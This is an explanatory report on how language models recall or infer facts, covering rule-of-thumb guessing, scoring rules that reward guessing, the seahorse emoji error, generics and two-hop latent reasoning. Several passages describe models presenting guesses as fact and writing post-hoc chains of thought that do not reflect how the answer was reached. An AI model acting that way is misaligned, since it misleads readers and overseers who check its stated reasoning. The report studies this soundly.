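# When language models infer facts instead of recalling them

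## What it means to recall a fact and what it means to infer one

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers questions by continuing text. Given the words "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model will most likely continue with "Sweden", which is correct. Lindgren, who wrote the Pippi Longstocking books, came from the Swedish town of Vimmerby. The model may have stored her birthplace because the training text mentioned it often enough. Or it may have stored only the general pattern that people with names like Astrid Lindgren tend to come from Sweden. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to criticize earlier studies that treated every correct answer as recalled, and it introduces test sets to distinguish these possibilities.

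Recall means producing a fact because the model learned that particular fact in training and stored it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Plausible inference means producing an answer because it fits a general pattern, without having stored the particular fact. The pattern is usually a rule of thumb that has exceptions.

Recall and inference give the same answer for Lindgren, so the answer alone cannot show which one the model used. They give different answers for Tove Jansson. She also wrote famous children's books in Swedish (the Moomin stories), and her name sounds about as Swedish as Lindgren's, but she was born in Helsinki. A model that has stored her birthplace will answer "Finland", while one that goes by her name will answer "Sweden". Exceptions like this, where the rule of thumb gives the wrong answer, make it possible to tell recall from inference.

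The answer about Jansson distinguishes recall from inference only in her case, though. A model that gets Jansson right may still rely on the name when asked about Lindgren. Even "Finland" could come from a subtler rule, if the model has learned that Jansson's name tends to appear near Finnish ones. An invented person makes a cleaner test, since there is nothing about her to recall. If a model consistently places a made-up Swedish-sounding name in Sweden, however the question is worded, it must be using the name.

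A model can also guess. Most models will name some city when asked for a birthplace, whether or not anything in the weights favours that city. Saynova and colleagues count an answer as guesswork when it has the right type but the model does not give it consistently as the question is rephrased. Plausible inference is more consistent, and can lead a model to give the same wrong answer to every phrasing, which makes it easy to mistake for knowledge.

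### Where a fact sits in a model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, called the token's hidden state, which each layer revises. Part of this revision is attention, which adds information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. In "Astrid Lindgren was born in", for example, attention can bring information about Lindgren into the hidden state of the last word. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The model's weights govern all of these steps and stay fixed while it answers, but they contain no list of birthplaces that a researcher could read.

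Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Tokyo, capital of, Japan). A question gives the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the object. To recall the fact, the model must have learned the whole triple, but it can infer a plausible object from less information. It can place someone called Kye Ji-Su in South Korea from the form of the name alone. It can even ignore the subject. Saynova and colleagues give the example of "Adam Doe was born in", which a model may complete with "London" only because "was born in" and "London" often appear together in the training text.

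This report concerns closed-book questions, which the model answers from its weights alone, without web search or documents. Some are single-hop questions, such as "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?", which require only one stored fact. Multi-hop questions require combining two or more facts, as in "What is the capital of the country where Astrid Lindgren was born?"

A model trained on a large part of the internet still has to infer some facts, because it cannot retain everything it has read. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measures recall for one kind of fact, references to scholarly works. The quality of recall depends on how many parameters (weights) the model has and how much of its training data deals with the topic, and it follows an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithms of these two quantities. Along the steep middle of the curve, recall improves steadily with each doubling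 of either quantity, and at the top it levels off. At the bottom, models have learned what a reference looks like and fabricate one in that form. Larger models improve mostly by recalling more of the rarely cited works, rather than by improving equally on every topic.

The curve accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation across 16 models from four families ($R^2 = 0.599$). That is a good fit for such a simple curve, and it suggests that invented references are an expected result of limited storage. However, the curve describes a trend across many models and topics, so it cannot show whether a model recalled or inferred a particular answer.

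A wrong inference produces a hallucination, which is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a model might infer from their names that Tove Jansson and Astrid Lindgren were both born in Sweden. Only the claim about Jansson is a hallucination, because Lindgren was born there. Counting hallucinations therefore misses every inference that happens to be correct.

### Answers that come with reasoning

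So far the model has answered in one word, but many current models first write step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Since 2024, developers have trained models specifically to produce long chains of thought, in a mode usually called thinking, which users of some models can switch on and off. When the question is factual, the chain of thought tends to contain intermediate facts, which are factual statements made on the way to the answer.

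A chain of thought can affect the answer because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A sentence about Helsinki in the middle of the reasoning, for example, can raise the probability of "Finland" at the end. But the hidden states may already favour "Sweden" before the model writes any reasoning, and continue to favour it whatever the reasoning contains. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what led the model to its answer.

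Suppose a model, asked for Jansson's country of birth, writes that Jansson is a common Swedish surname, that she wrote in Swedish, that she grew up in Stockholm, and that she was therefore born in Sweden. The claims about her surname and language are true, but the model made up the Stockholm childhood, and its conclusion is false. This is a confabulated derivation, meaning a step-by-step argument for a factual answer that reads well but either rests on invented facts or an overextended rule, or did not produce the answer.

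That definition covers two quite different failures.

1. The written inference does produce the answer, but a premise is invented or a rule is stretched too far. Logicians call an argument like this unsound, and "unsound derivation" is a fair name for it. The model wrote "Stockholm", and "Stockholm" pushed it to "Sweden".
2. The answer comes first, and the model writes a derivation to fit it. This is post-hoc rationalisation. The name alone had already settled the matter, and the sentence about Stockholm is there because a derivation ending in "Sweden" needs something of the kind.

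The printed text could be identical in both. What differs is what would happen if someone changed it. Replace "Stockholm" with "Helsinki" halfway through and let the model carry on. In an unsound derivation the answer should move to Finland, or at least waver. In a post-hoc rationalisation it should stay where it was. (Real cases can be mixtures, with a model leaning towards an answer at the start and its own reasoning pushing it the rest of the way.)

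Unsound derivations and post-hoc rationalisations can both be described as "bad reasoning", but they may need different remedies. Checking each intermediate fact against an encyclopedia will catch an unsound derivation if the problem is an invented premise. It may not catch a post-hoc rationalisation, because every statement in one can be true. For example, a model could guess "Sweden" from Lindgren's name and then write three accurate sentences about her childhood in Vimmerby. The answer and the reasons would be right, but the model would not have used those reasons to reach the answer. An unsound derivation can still be entirely faithful, in that it shows the steps the model actually took, so the reader can see exactly how the model went wrong.

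A model can reasonably use a rule of thumb when it doesn't know a fact. If asked where a stranger is from, for example, it can write "Probably Sweden, judging by the name." It goes wrong when it leaves out "probably" or invents a biography in place of the fact it lacks.

### The same distinction in people

Psychologists made this distinction for human memory decades ago. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) studied how people answer geography questions when they have no ready answer, so that a teaching program called SCHOLAR could use the same methods. One student, asked where Africa might grow rice, considered what rice needs (plenty of water, a warm climate, flat land) and correctly named the Nile region. The same method gave a tentative yes for Florida, but the paper reports that Florida grew no rice. People also estimate temperature from latitude,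 but this fails for coastal Peru, where a cold current keeps the climate cooler than its closeness to the equator suggests. Collins and colleagues distinguish general knowledge about temperature from specific knowledge about the temperature of coastal Peru, which is analogous to the Jansson example above.

*A Theory of Sentence Memory as Part of A General Theory* (Anderson, Budiu and Reder, 2001) describes experiments from 1982 in which Lynne Reder compared the two processes. Participants read stories and then judged either whether a sentence had appeared in the story or whether it was plausible given the story. They were tested immediately, 20 minutes later or two days later. With longer delays, people became slower and much less accurate at recognising what they had read, but their plausibility judgements got slightly faster, with about as many errors as before. Anderson and colleagues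 could reproduce the plausibility results with a computer model in which people first try to retrieve the sentence 78 per cent of the time in the immediate test, 37 per cent after 20 minutes and 3 per cent after two days. These percentages are outputs of the model rather than direct observations.

Reder's work was among the first evidence that people often infer an answer without searching their memory for it first. Until then, the accepted view was that they infer only when the search fails, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Factors that Affect Strategy Selection in Question Answering*. Language models, too, may infer facts they could have recalled. A model might well have Lindgren's birthplace stored and still infer it from her name.

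"Confabulation" is a term from neurology. *Artery of Percheron Infarction as an Unusual Cause of Korsakoff's Syndrome* (Zhou, Fox and colleagues, 2015) defines it as false memories that arise, "not deliberately", in a patient with amnesia. Some patients confabulate only when asked a question. Others do so unprompted and may act on their false memories. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* describes a retired psychiatrist, hospitalised after a ruptured aneurysm, who was convinced that she worked at the clinic and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. People with her disorder justify what they do with invented stories, which closely resembles post-hoc rationalisation.

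The comparison is a loose one. These patients have lost memories, and their false ideas mostly go back to real experiences, whereas a model that invents a reference may never have stored anything about the work. Patients also confabulate mainly about their own lives, though *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a woman whose confabulation extended to general knowledge. But in both cases a fluent false account fills a gap, and we need not assume an intention to deceive.

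### Four views of a factual answer

Researchers who study how models answer factual questions lean towards one of four accounts.

- **Educated guessing.** Many factual answers are plausible inferences from cues such as a name, a category or the wording of the question.
- **Combining.** The model has stored the separate facts and joins them into an answer that its training text may never have stated.
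- **Reaching a memory.** The model has stored the answer itself but cannot produce it on a plain request, and reasoning helps to bring it out.
- **Justifying.** The model is already set to give its answer, and it writes the reasoning to support it.

The third of these depends on the idea of an encoded fact, which is one that a model can reproduce in a context like the one it was trained on, whether or not it can answer a direct question about it. For example, a model might correctly complete the sentence in an encyclopedia article that gives Lindgren's birthplace, but fail when asked where she was born. In the title of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), an empty shelf stands for a fact the model never encoded, and a lost key for one it encoded but can't access.

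The four accounts can all be true of one model on different questions. They part on three points.

One question is whether recall and inference can be told apart inside the model. If inference is a separate process, the model's hidden states should differ between when it guesses a birthplace from Lindgren's name and when it recalls a stored one.

We can also test what reasoning does by measuring whether it makes factual answers more accurate. If reasoning combines facts, it should help mostly with multi-hop questions, which require several facts. If it helps the model recall a fact, it should also help with single-hop questions, which require only one. If it only justifies an answer the model has already settled on, it should help with neither.

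The last is how far to trust an answer that comes with reasoning. If the model didn't use the intermediate facts it states, a reader who checks them isn't checking the basis for the answer.

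## The view that many factual answers are educated guesses

According to the educated-guessing account, models may recall some facts, but recall explains less of a good test score than others have claimed. The account grew out of a several-year-old argument about one test.

### From knowledge bases to educated guesses

A knowledge base is a database that stores facts as triples. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni and colleagues asked whether a language model could do the same job. Their test, LAMA, takes a triple such as (Paris, capital of, France), turns it into a sentence with a gap ("Paris is the capital of ___") and counts the model right if its first choice matches the last item in the triple. Models such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words anywhere in a sentence, filled many of these gaps correctly. Petroni and colleagues concluded that one could extract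 facts from a model with no database attached.

Critics soon objected that a model can fill a gap correctly without having stored the triple. Poerner and colleagues (2020) argued that many names in LAMA made the answers easy to guess. An Italian-sounding name, for example, suggests a birthplace in Italy. When they removed the questions that a model could answer from the name, accuracy dropped. Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), found that the wording around the subject largely determined the answers, whichever subject the prompt contained. A model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" is likewise guessing from the wording of the prompt.

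Neither result quite shows what causes an answer. Questions without a helpful name may also concern more obscure people, in which case accuracy would drop even for a model that relied entirely on recall. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate the cause itself. Their opening example is "Barack Obama was born in ___". A model might fill the gap with whatever place appears most often alongside Obama in its training text, with the word "born" making no difference. In their example that place is Chicago. (Obama was born in Honolulu.)

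Changing how often Obama and Chicago appear together and retraining the model would show whether this affects its answer, but doing so for thousands of facts would take far too much computation. Elazar and colleagues instead used the text the models had already seen, English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. They counted how many sentences each subject shared with each possible object. For every subject, they then measured how much more often the model chose the object with the most shared sentences than the runner-up.

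A fair comparison has to allow for the raw counts, because a subject's most frequent companion also tends to share many sentences with it in absolute terms. Elazar and colleagues sorted the pairs into five bands by count, estimated the effect within each band, and averaged the results, weighting each band by its size:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_{z} P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

Here $Y$ is the event that the model chooses the object, $X$ is the event that the object is the one that appears most often with the subject, and $Z$ is the band. The notation $do(X)$ means setting $X$ by intervention, as the retraining experiment would, instead of observing it.

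They also needed sentences in which the most frequent companion would be the wrong answer, so they wrote 194 "anti-patterns", which call for the same type of answer but mean something else. "Safari is a product of ___" has the anti-pattern "Safari was sold to ___". A model that answers "Apple" to both is going by the word "Safari". (The model in their example answered "Apple" and then "Boeing", so there at least the wording mattered.)

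The same method gave estimates for two other influences: whether an object was the one that appeared most often with the phrase, regardless of the subject, and whether the exact sentence had appeared in the training text. The table shows all three effects for 32 models, in percentage points.

| Model | Exact sentence seen | Most frequent with the phrase | Most frequent with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
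| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 retrained copies of BERT-base (mean) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

Appearing with the subject more often than any other object does makes an object about 18.5 points more likely to be BERT-base's answer. Elazar and colleagues checked whether this was only because correct answers tend to appear often with their subjects. To test this, they used an imaginary model that always answers correctly, and its effect was 0.23 points. An imaginary model that always follows co-occurrence scores 100, and models with random weights scored close to zero.

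The averages hide large differences between relations. Across the 25 copies of BERT, the effect of the most frequent companion was 57.64 for capitals and 57.73 for manufacturers, but only 1.93 for places of birth and 0.01 for occupations. This weakens the Obama example, because birthplace is one of the relations where co-occurrence matters least. The models may still have guessed birthplaces rather than recalled them, either from the form of the name, which none of the three measures captures, or in some other way because they knew little about birthplaces. The high figure for capitals is also ambiguous, because a model that has stored "Paris, capital of, France" and one that picks Paris's most frequent companion both answer "France".

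Elazar and colleagues also tracked how these effects developed by saving their RoBERTa model after every pass through the training text. In this one small model, broad associations developed before verbatim memory. The effect of the term that most often appeared with the subject had settled after about 20 passes. The effect of having seen the exact sentence stayed near zero for the first 30 passes, then rose slowly to 5.39 by the end of training.

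This is the most careful of the early studies, and it gives the guessing view solid but partial support. The effects are under 20 points, so many answers could still come from recall. The method also assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both the co-occurrence counts and the answers, which nobody can test, and the models are tiny by present standards. Larger models store more facts, so they probably guess less on the facts that LAMA covers, but people also ask them about far more obscure ones.

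### Why training produces guesses

During training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then gives it a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a lower probability means a larger penalty. A rule of thumb reduces the penalty even when the model has stored none of the facts behind the rule.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the training text names the birth country of many people with Swedish-sounding names, that 80 per cent of them were born in Sweden, and that there are 50 possible countries. A model with no idea spreads its probability evenly and pays $\ln 50 \approx 3.91$ each time. A model with the rule gives Sweden 0.8 and divides the other 0.2 among the remaining 49 countries. Its average penalty is

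$$-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{49} \approx 1.28.$$

A model that had stored every birthplace would predict birthplaces with almost no error. One regularity gives two-thirds of the benefit of storing thousands of separate facts. A model with limited room in its weights will learn such regularities wherever they exist and apply them to people it has never read about.

So far this explains why a model has a guess ready, but not why it states the guess flatly. *Worth Reading* (2026), a blog post, reports a popular explanation from the writer Scott Alexander, who argues that models produce "shameless guesses" because training rewards correct answers and does not penalise incorrect ones. A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that this misdescribes next-token training, in which a model never commits to a single guess and is penalised for any probability it puts on the wrong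 tokens. The objection is correct about next-token training. In the illustration, a model that gave Sweden a probability of 0.99 would do worse on average than one that gave it 0.8, so this kind of training does not favour overconfidence.

When the model prints its most likely token, the reader sees "Sweden" but not the 0.8 probability assigned to it. Phrases like "probably Sweden" are also rare in encyclopedias, which supply much of the text about birthplaces, so the model learns to continue in a confident tone. Developers also train and compare models on tests, where Alexander's description fits much better.

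Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so answering raises its expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. On 100 questions where a guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right, a model that guesses will score about 10 and rank above a model that answers "I don't know", which will score 0.

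The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Let $t$ be the confidence that a model ought to have before it answers, and let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then earns more than abstaining on average when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0.$$

Multiplying through by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$, so the best policy is to answer only if confidence exceeds $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is one point at $t = 0.5$, three at $t = 0.75$, and nine at $t = 0.9$.

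School exams sometimes do this, usually with a smaller penalty. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten, who sets zoology exams, deducts 0.3 points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises a student's expected score if the chance of being right is above $0.3/1.3$, or about 23 per cent. A blind pick from four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so it still helps very slightly.

A better scoring rule would cut out wild guesses, but it would not make a model recall facts it now infers. In the Swedish names example, with a threshold of 0.75, answering "Sweden" from the name alone earns $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, so a model should still give that answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the same answer loses a full point on average, so the model should abstain. In both cases, the model has no information about the person beyond the name. The rule also assumes that the model's confidence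 is accurate, and a model that applies a rule of thumb too broadly may well be confident in a wrong answer.

### Exceptions as a test

Researchers can also use exceptions like Jansson's birthplace to estimate how much of a test a model answers from recall.

Suppose a rule holds for 80 of 100 items. A model has stored half of the 100 items, regardless of whether they follow the rule, and applies the rule to the rest.

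| | Items | Recalled | Inferred from the rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular items | 80 | 40 | 40, all correct | 80 (100%) |
| Exceptions | 20 | 10 | 10, all wrong | 10 (50%) |
| All items | 100 | 50 | 50 | 90 (90%) |

The model scores 90 per cent overall although it has stored only half of the facts. A model that had stored none of them would still score 80 per cent by following the rule. Accuracy on exceptions is a better estimate of recall, because the rule doesn't help there. In general, if the rule holds for a share $s$ of the items and the model recalls a share $r$, its overall accuracy is $s + (1-s)r$, while its accuracy on exceptions is $r$.

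The estimate depends on the model having stored exceptions as often as regular items. There is good reason to doubt this, because people are more likely to write about a fact when it is unusual. An article on Tove Jansson is likely to mention that she was a Finn who wrote in Swedish, but articles on Swedish authors rarely mention that they wrote in Swedish.

The training penalty also favours storing exceptions when the weights have room for only some of the facts. Once a model has the rule about Swedish names, storing the birthplace of a regular case reduces the penalty by only $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ per mention. Storing an exception reduces it by about 5.5, or 25 times as much. Suppose the model in the table had stored 16 of the 20 exceptions and still only 40 of the 80 regular items. It would score 80 per cent on exceptions, although it had stored just 56 per cent of the facts. Tests built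 on famous exceptions can therefore greatly overstate how much a model recalls.

An error in the other direction is also possible. A model may have stored the exception and still give the answer that the rule suggests, because the common association is stronger than the rare one. Researchers call this knowledge overshadowing. If a model has learned from some sentence that Obama was born in Honolulu, but thousands of other sentences link him to Chicago, the second association may win. In the table, if the rule overrode 4 of the 10 exceptions the model had stored, its score on exceptions would fall to 30 per cent. That is a correct measure of how often the model produces the fact and an underestimate of what its weights contain. On the regular items the same thing would go unnoticed, because there the common association and the stored fact agree. (Facts can also be hard to reach simply because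 they are rare, with no competing association, which is a matter for the view that reasoning helps recall.)

A low score on exceptions is good evidence that a model is using a rule, though it may also have stored the fact. A high score on exceptions is weaker evidence that the model recalls the answers to ordinary items. The PrISM datasets of Saynova and colleagues sort answers more finely than a test on exceptions can.

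### The seahorse emoji

The best-known exception of recent years involves the seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that defines which characters computers share, includes a tropical fish, a dolphin, a shark, a lobster and a jellyfish, but no seahorse. Users first noticed chatbots saying that one exists in October 2024, according to Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji*, and discussion peaked about a year later.

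In 2025 many models wrongly answered that a seahorse emoji exists, and some then tried repeatedly to print it and failed. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5 producing horses, unicorns and various sea creatures, with remarks such as "Wait, no, yes, here you go". Claude did little better. Smaller models made the same mistake. In one sample answer from SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a hobby project from September 2025, Mistral Small 3.2 begins with "Yes!", prints a unicorn, and then answers that there is no seahorse emoji.

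There is no seahorse emoji, but language models often answer that there is. Most accounts of this error rely on an analysis by Theia Vogel, an independent researcher. duncan.dev's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* quotes her suggestion that models may make it because so many people in the training data believe the emoji exists. Models may also have generalised from the other aquatic animals in Unicode, as people plausibly did too. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

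Only the second of these is plausible inference. If the training text contains enough people insisting that they remember a seahorse emoji, a model could learn that falsehood and repeat it without applying any rule about sea animals. The seahorse example doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a seahorse emoji is both a natural extension of the pattern and the subject of a widespread false memory. An animal that has no emoji, and that people don't misremember as having one, would make a better test.

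Vogel also explained why the models keep producing the wrong emoji after they have said yes, as Spicker (2026) recounts in *The Model Has No Seahorse*. She used the logit lens, which converts the hidden states of intermediate layers into tokens as if each layer were the last. In the late layers she found something that worked like "seahorse" plus "emoji". The final step had to turn this into a token, but no token for a seahorse emoji exists, so the model printed the nearest emoji, such as a fish or a horse. With the wrong emoji now part of its input, the model could then comment that this was not a seahorse, try again, and miss again.

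Spicker concludes that the failure differs from ordinary hallucination because the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its vocabulary falls short. This seems wrong, or at least incomplete. Vocabulary explains which emoji the model prints, but models also say in plain words that a seahorse emoji exists, which is a false statement about the world, before they have tried to print one.

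Later models do better. Opper, a software company, has several models answer a question, read one another's answers and vote. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all voted no, while the older GPT-5 answered that the emoji had been in Unicode for years. The models had seen each other's arguments, and at least one model cited web pages in Opper's other sessions, so the votes don't cleanly measure what each model would answer alone and without looking anything up.

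Kimi K2.5 answered in three sessions that a seahorse emoji exists, but gave a different history each time. In the first, the other models quote it as claiming that Unicode approved the emoji in September 2022. In Opper's *Is there such thing as a seahorse emoji?* it dated the approval to 2019 and gave the code number for the seal emoji. In another Opper session it dated the approval to 2018 and described the emoji as yellow or orange with a curled tail, then withdrew the claim and said that it had confused a declined proposal with an approval. If the model were recalling a stored fact, the date should not change between sessions. The pattern fits a model that consistently infers that the emoji exists and invents the details each time.

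Newer models may still be guessing about other emoji even though they answer correctly about the seahorse. Their correct answers mention the 2018 proposal and the false memory, so they draw on what people have written about this emoji in particular. The seahorse has become a famous exception, and a model can now store it while still applying the same rule to every other animal.

Models' answers also depend on whether the question assumes that the thing exists. In a fourth Opper session, which asked for a simple message containing the seahorse emoji, all six models voted to present one, though two had noted that it doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) measured a similar effect on a much larger scale, with questions about concepts that do not exist. Models wrongly treated a concept as real 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what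 it meant, which takes its existence for granted. Every definition they gave was either inferred from the concept's name or simply invented.

### Rules that allow exceptions

Rules of thumb are hard to handle even when someone states them explicitly. Linguists call sentences such as "Birds fly" "generics". People accept them as true while knowing that there are exceptions, such as penguins. Reasoning with generics is called default reasoning. For example, someone who is told that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, but withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

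Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of this kind. In the penguin pattern, a rule about a narrower group should override the rule about the wider one. In another, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, and the right response is to draw no conclusion about Nixon. One of the less obvious patterns runs from "Adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license" to the tentative conclusion that Mary isn't an adult. GPT-4 accepted that inference and Mixtral 8x7B did not. (Some readers will side with Mixtral. The study scored answers against expert judgement rather than what people ordinarily say.)

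Several leading models did well, but most either failed to separate tentative conclusions from strictly logical ones or treated generics as having no exceptions. Writing out a chain of thought often lowered accuracy. Among models that scored above 75 per cent when answering directly, the average drop was 11.14 per cent, with wide variation between models (a standard deviation of 15.74).

Reading "Birds fly" as "All birds fly" is the same mistake that turns a reasonable guess about Tove Jansson into a false statement. But this is indirect evidence about factual answers, because Kirkpatrick and Sterken put every premise in the prompt so that background knowledge would play no part. A model asked about Jansson gets no premises and has to supply both the rule and the exception from its weights. It could reason flawlessly about Tweety and still answer "Sweden" because it never stored where Jansson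 was born.

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, come closer to stored knowledge, since their twelve models had to judge general statements with no premises at all. People accept "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. Two quantities explain much of this: prevalence $P$, which is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property (0 to 100), and cue validity $C$, which is how strongly the property points to the kind (−3 to +3). For statements that attribute a property to a kind, earlier work on human ratings gives the acceptability $A$, also from −3 to +3, as

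$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01(P \times C).$$

With assumed values, a statement about a rare but distinctive property ($P = 10$, $C = 2.5$) scores about 1.2, a clear acceptance, while one about a common but undistinctive property ($P = 60$, $C = -1$) scores near zero. Yet a particular member is six times as likely to have the second property. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is an acceptable sentence, for example, but a poor basis for guessing whether a particular mosquito does.

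The models weighed prevalence against cue validity much as people do, though less clearly, and gave the most weight to whether the statement was factually true. Most of the larger ones rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, even though any given Canadian is very likely to be right-handed. A model can therefore reject a generalization that would be a good guess about an individual, or accept one that would be a poor guess. If it bases its guesses about individuals on the generalizations it accepts, it will overextend some rules and neglect others. Abassy and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from 2022 and 2024, in which models treated generics as universal claims and struggled with the exceptions. None of these studies traced a factual error back to a generic that the model accepted, so it remains unknown whether the same habit produces wrong answers to plain factual questions.

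### Whether guessing is a fault

It is reasonable for a model to fall back on a rule of thumb when it lacks a fact, though much of this evidence sounds like criticism. Elazar and colleagues accept this. They write that if a good model has never read where Enrico Fermi was born, it should use his Italian name to guess "Rome", which is correct. A model that answered "Oslo" or picked a city at random would be no more honest and much less useful.

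They argue that this excuse doesn't cover the models they tested, because the facts came from Wikipedia and so had appeared in the training text. But they concede elsewhere that the models may not have retained all of these facts. Guessing is as sensible for a fact that a model read but did not store as for one it never saw. The excuse fails only in cases of overshadowing, where the model has stored the fact but answers from the rule instead.

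The remaining problem is that the model does not mark its guess as a guess. A phrase such as "judging by the name" is more informative than a probability like "80 per cent" because it shows the rule behind the guess. A reader who knows that Jansson belonged to Finland's Swedish-speaking minority can then see why the rule fails for her.

Results from *PhantomBench* suggest that marking guesses properly is difficult. Gemma 3 accepted non-existent concepts 73.3 per cent of the time and Mistral 33.9 per cent, against 9.1 per cent for Qwen 2.5 and 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. But models that often declined to answer about non-existent concepts also tended to decline more often about real ones, so the lower rates may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. If a model says "I'm not sure" about everything, readers can't tell its guesses from its knowledge. To mark only its guesses, a model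 would need some internal difference between recalling a birthplace and inferring one from a name, and its wording would have to depend on that difference.

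## The view that models combine stored facts into new answers

A model that has stored two facts may be able to combine them into a third that was not in its training data. If the first two are true, the third usually is too, so an inferred answer is not necessarily a guess.

The question "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" combines two facts. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The number 86 is the bridge because it appears in both facts. Hardly any text connects Tesla with radon, so a model that reliably answers "radon" probably uses 86 as an intermediate step.

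Combining facts would save a lot of storage. Suppose a model has stored 20 facts about each of 1,000 things, and each fact links that thing to another of the 1,000. These 20,000 facts determine the answers to 1,000 × 20 × 20 = 400,000 two-hop questions.

A model can combine facts in writing: "Tesla died at 86. Element 86 is radon." Each sentence needs only one stored fact. Giving "radon" as the first word is much harder, because the model has to do both lookups inside its layers, one after the other, and the 86 exists only as a pattern in the hidden states. Researchers call this latent reasoning. It matters to anyone who reads chains of thought, because a model that can combine facts this way can also leave that step out of its written reasoning.

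### Right answers without any joining

Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and her name appears near "United States" in many documents, so a model could answer correctly from that co-occurrence without having stored her birth year. It could also guess the United States because that country has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other.

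One set of tests from late 2024 was built to exclude such shortcuts. The researchers dropped questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in the training text, chose relations that do not give the answer away, and removed cases where a model could guess or could answer from part of the question. When the best models could give both facts separately, they combined them without writing out any intermediate steps about 80 per cent of the time if the link between the facts was a country, but only about 5 per cent if it was a year.

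With a gap that wide, an overall average reflects the mix of questions more than the models' ability. The filter also has a drawback, because it removes every question that might have a shortcut, even those a model would have answered by combining facts.

### Joining invented facts

Searching everything a large model was trained on is very hard, so Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts. They made up 693 chains of facts, such as one in which Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned four models on these facts, which means training them further on a small amount of new text. The models were Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are small open models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

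For 450 of the chains, the training text also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer, so that the models could learn to join facts. For the other 243, the test chains, it included only the two separate facts. Neither the fine-tuning text nor any web page linked the first person in a test chain to the city, so a model could not have memorised the answer or picked it up from co-occurrence. A score above chance would have to come from joining the two facts.

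None of the four models scored above chance when they had to answer at once, although they recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Balesni and colleagues could also check the probabilities that the two open models gave to possible answers, and the correct city was no more probable than a city taken from another question.

Models did better when one of the two facts was real. After training on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. No document had connected this Kevin with Python's creator, so the model must have combined the two facts. Models also succeeded with two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

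The success is stronger evidence than the failure. One clean case of a model joining facts is enough to prove that models can do it, whereas the failure may come from how the models were trained. Fine-tuning teaches a fact in isolation, but during its original training a model sees a real fact in many settings. Balesni and colleagues make this point, and they also warn that success on real-world questions may only mean that the facts appeared together in the training text.

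### Why two stored facts may fail to connect

The order in which a model stores facts across its layers cannot fully explain why it fails to combine them. The layers run in one direction, so if the model finds Russ's spouse at layer 20 but Hay's birthplace is stored at layer 10, it has already passed the second fact by the time it needs it. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy would be around 50 per cent instead of at chance. Balesni and colleagues tested the explanation by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still could not combine them.

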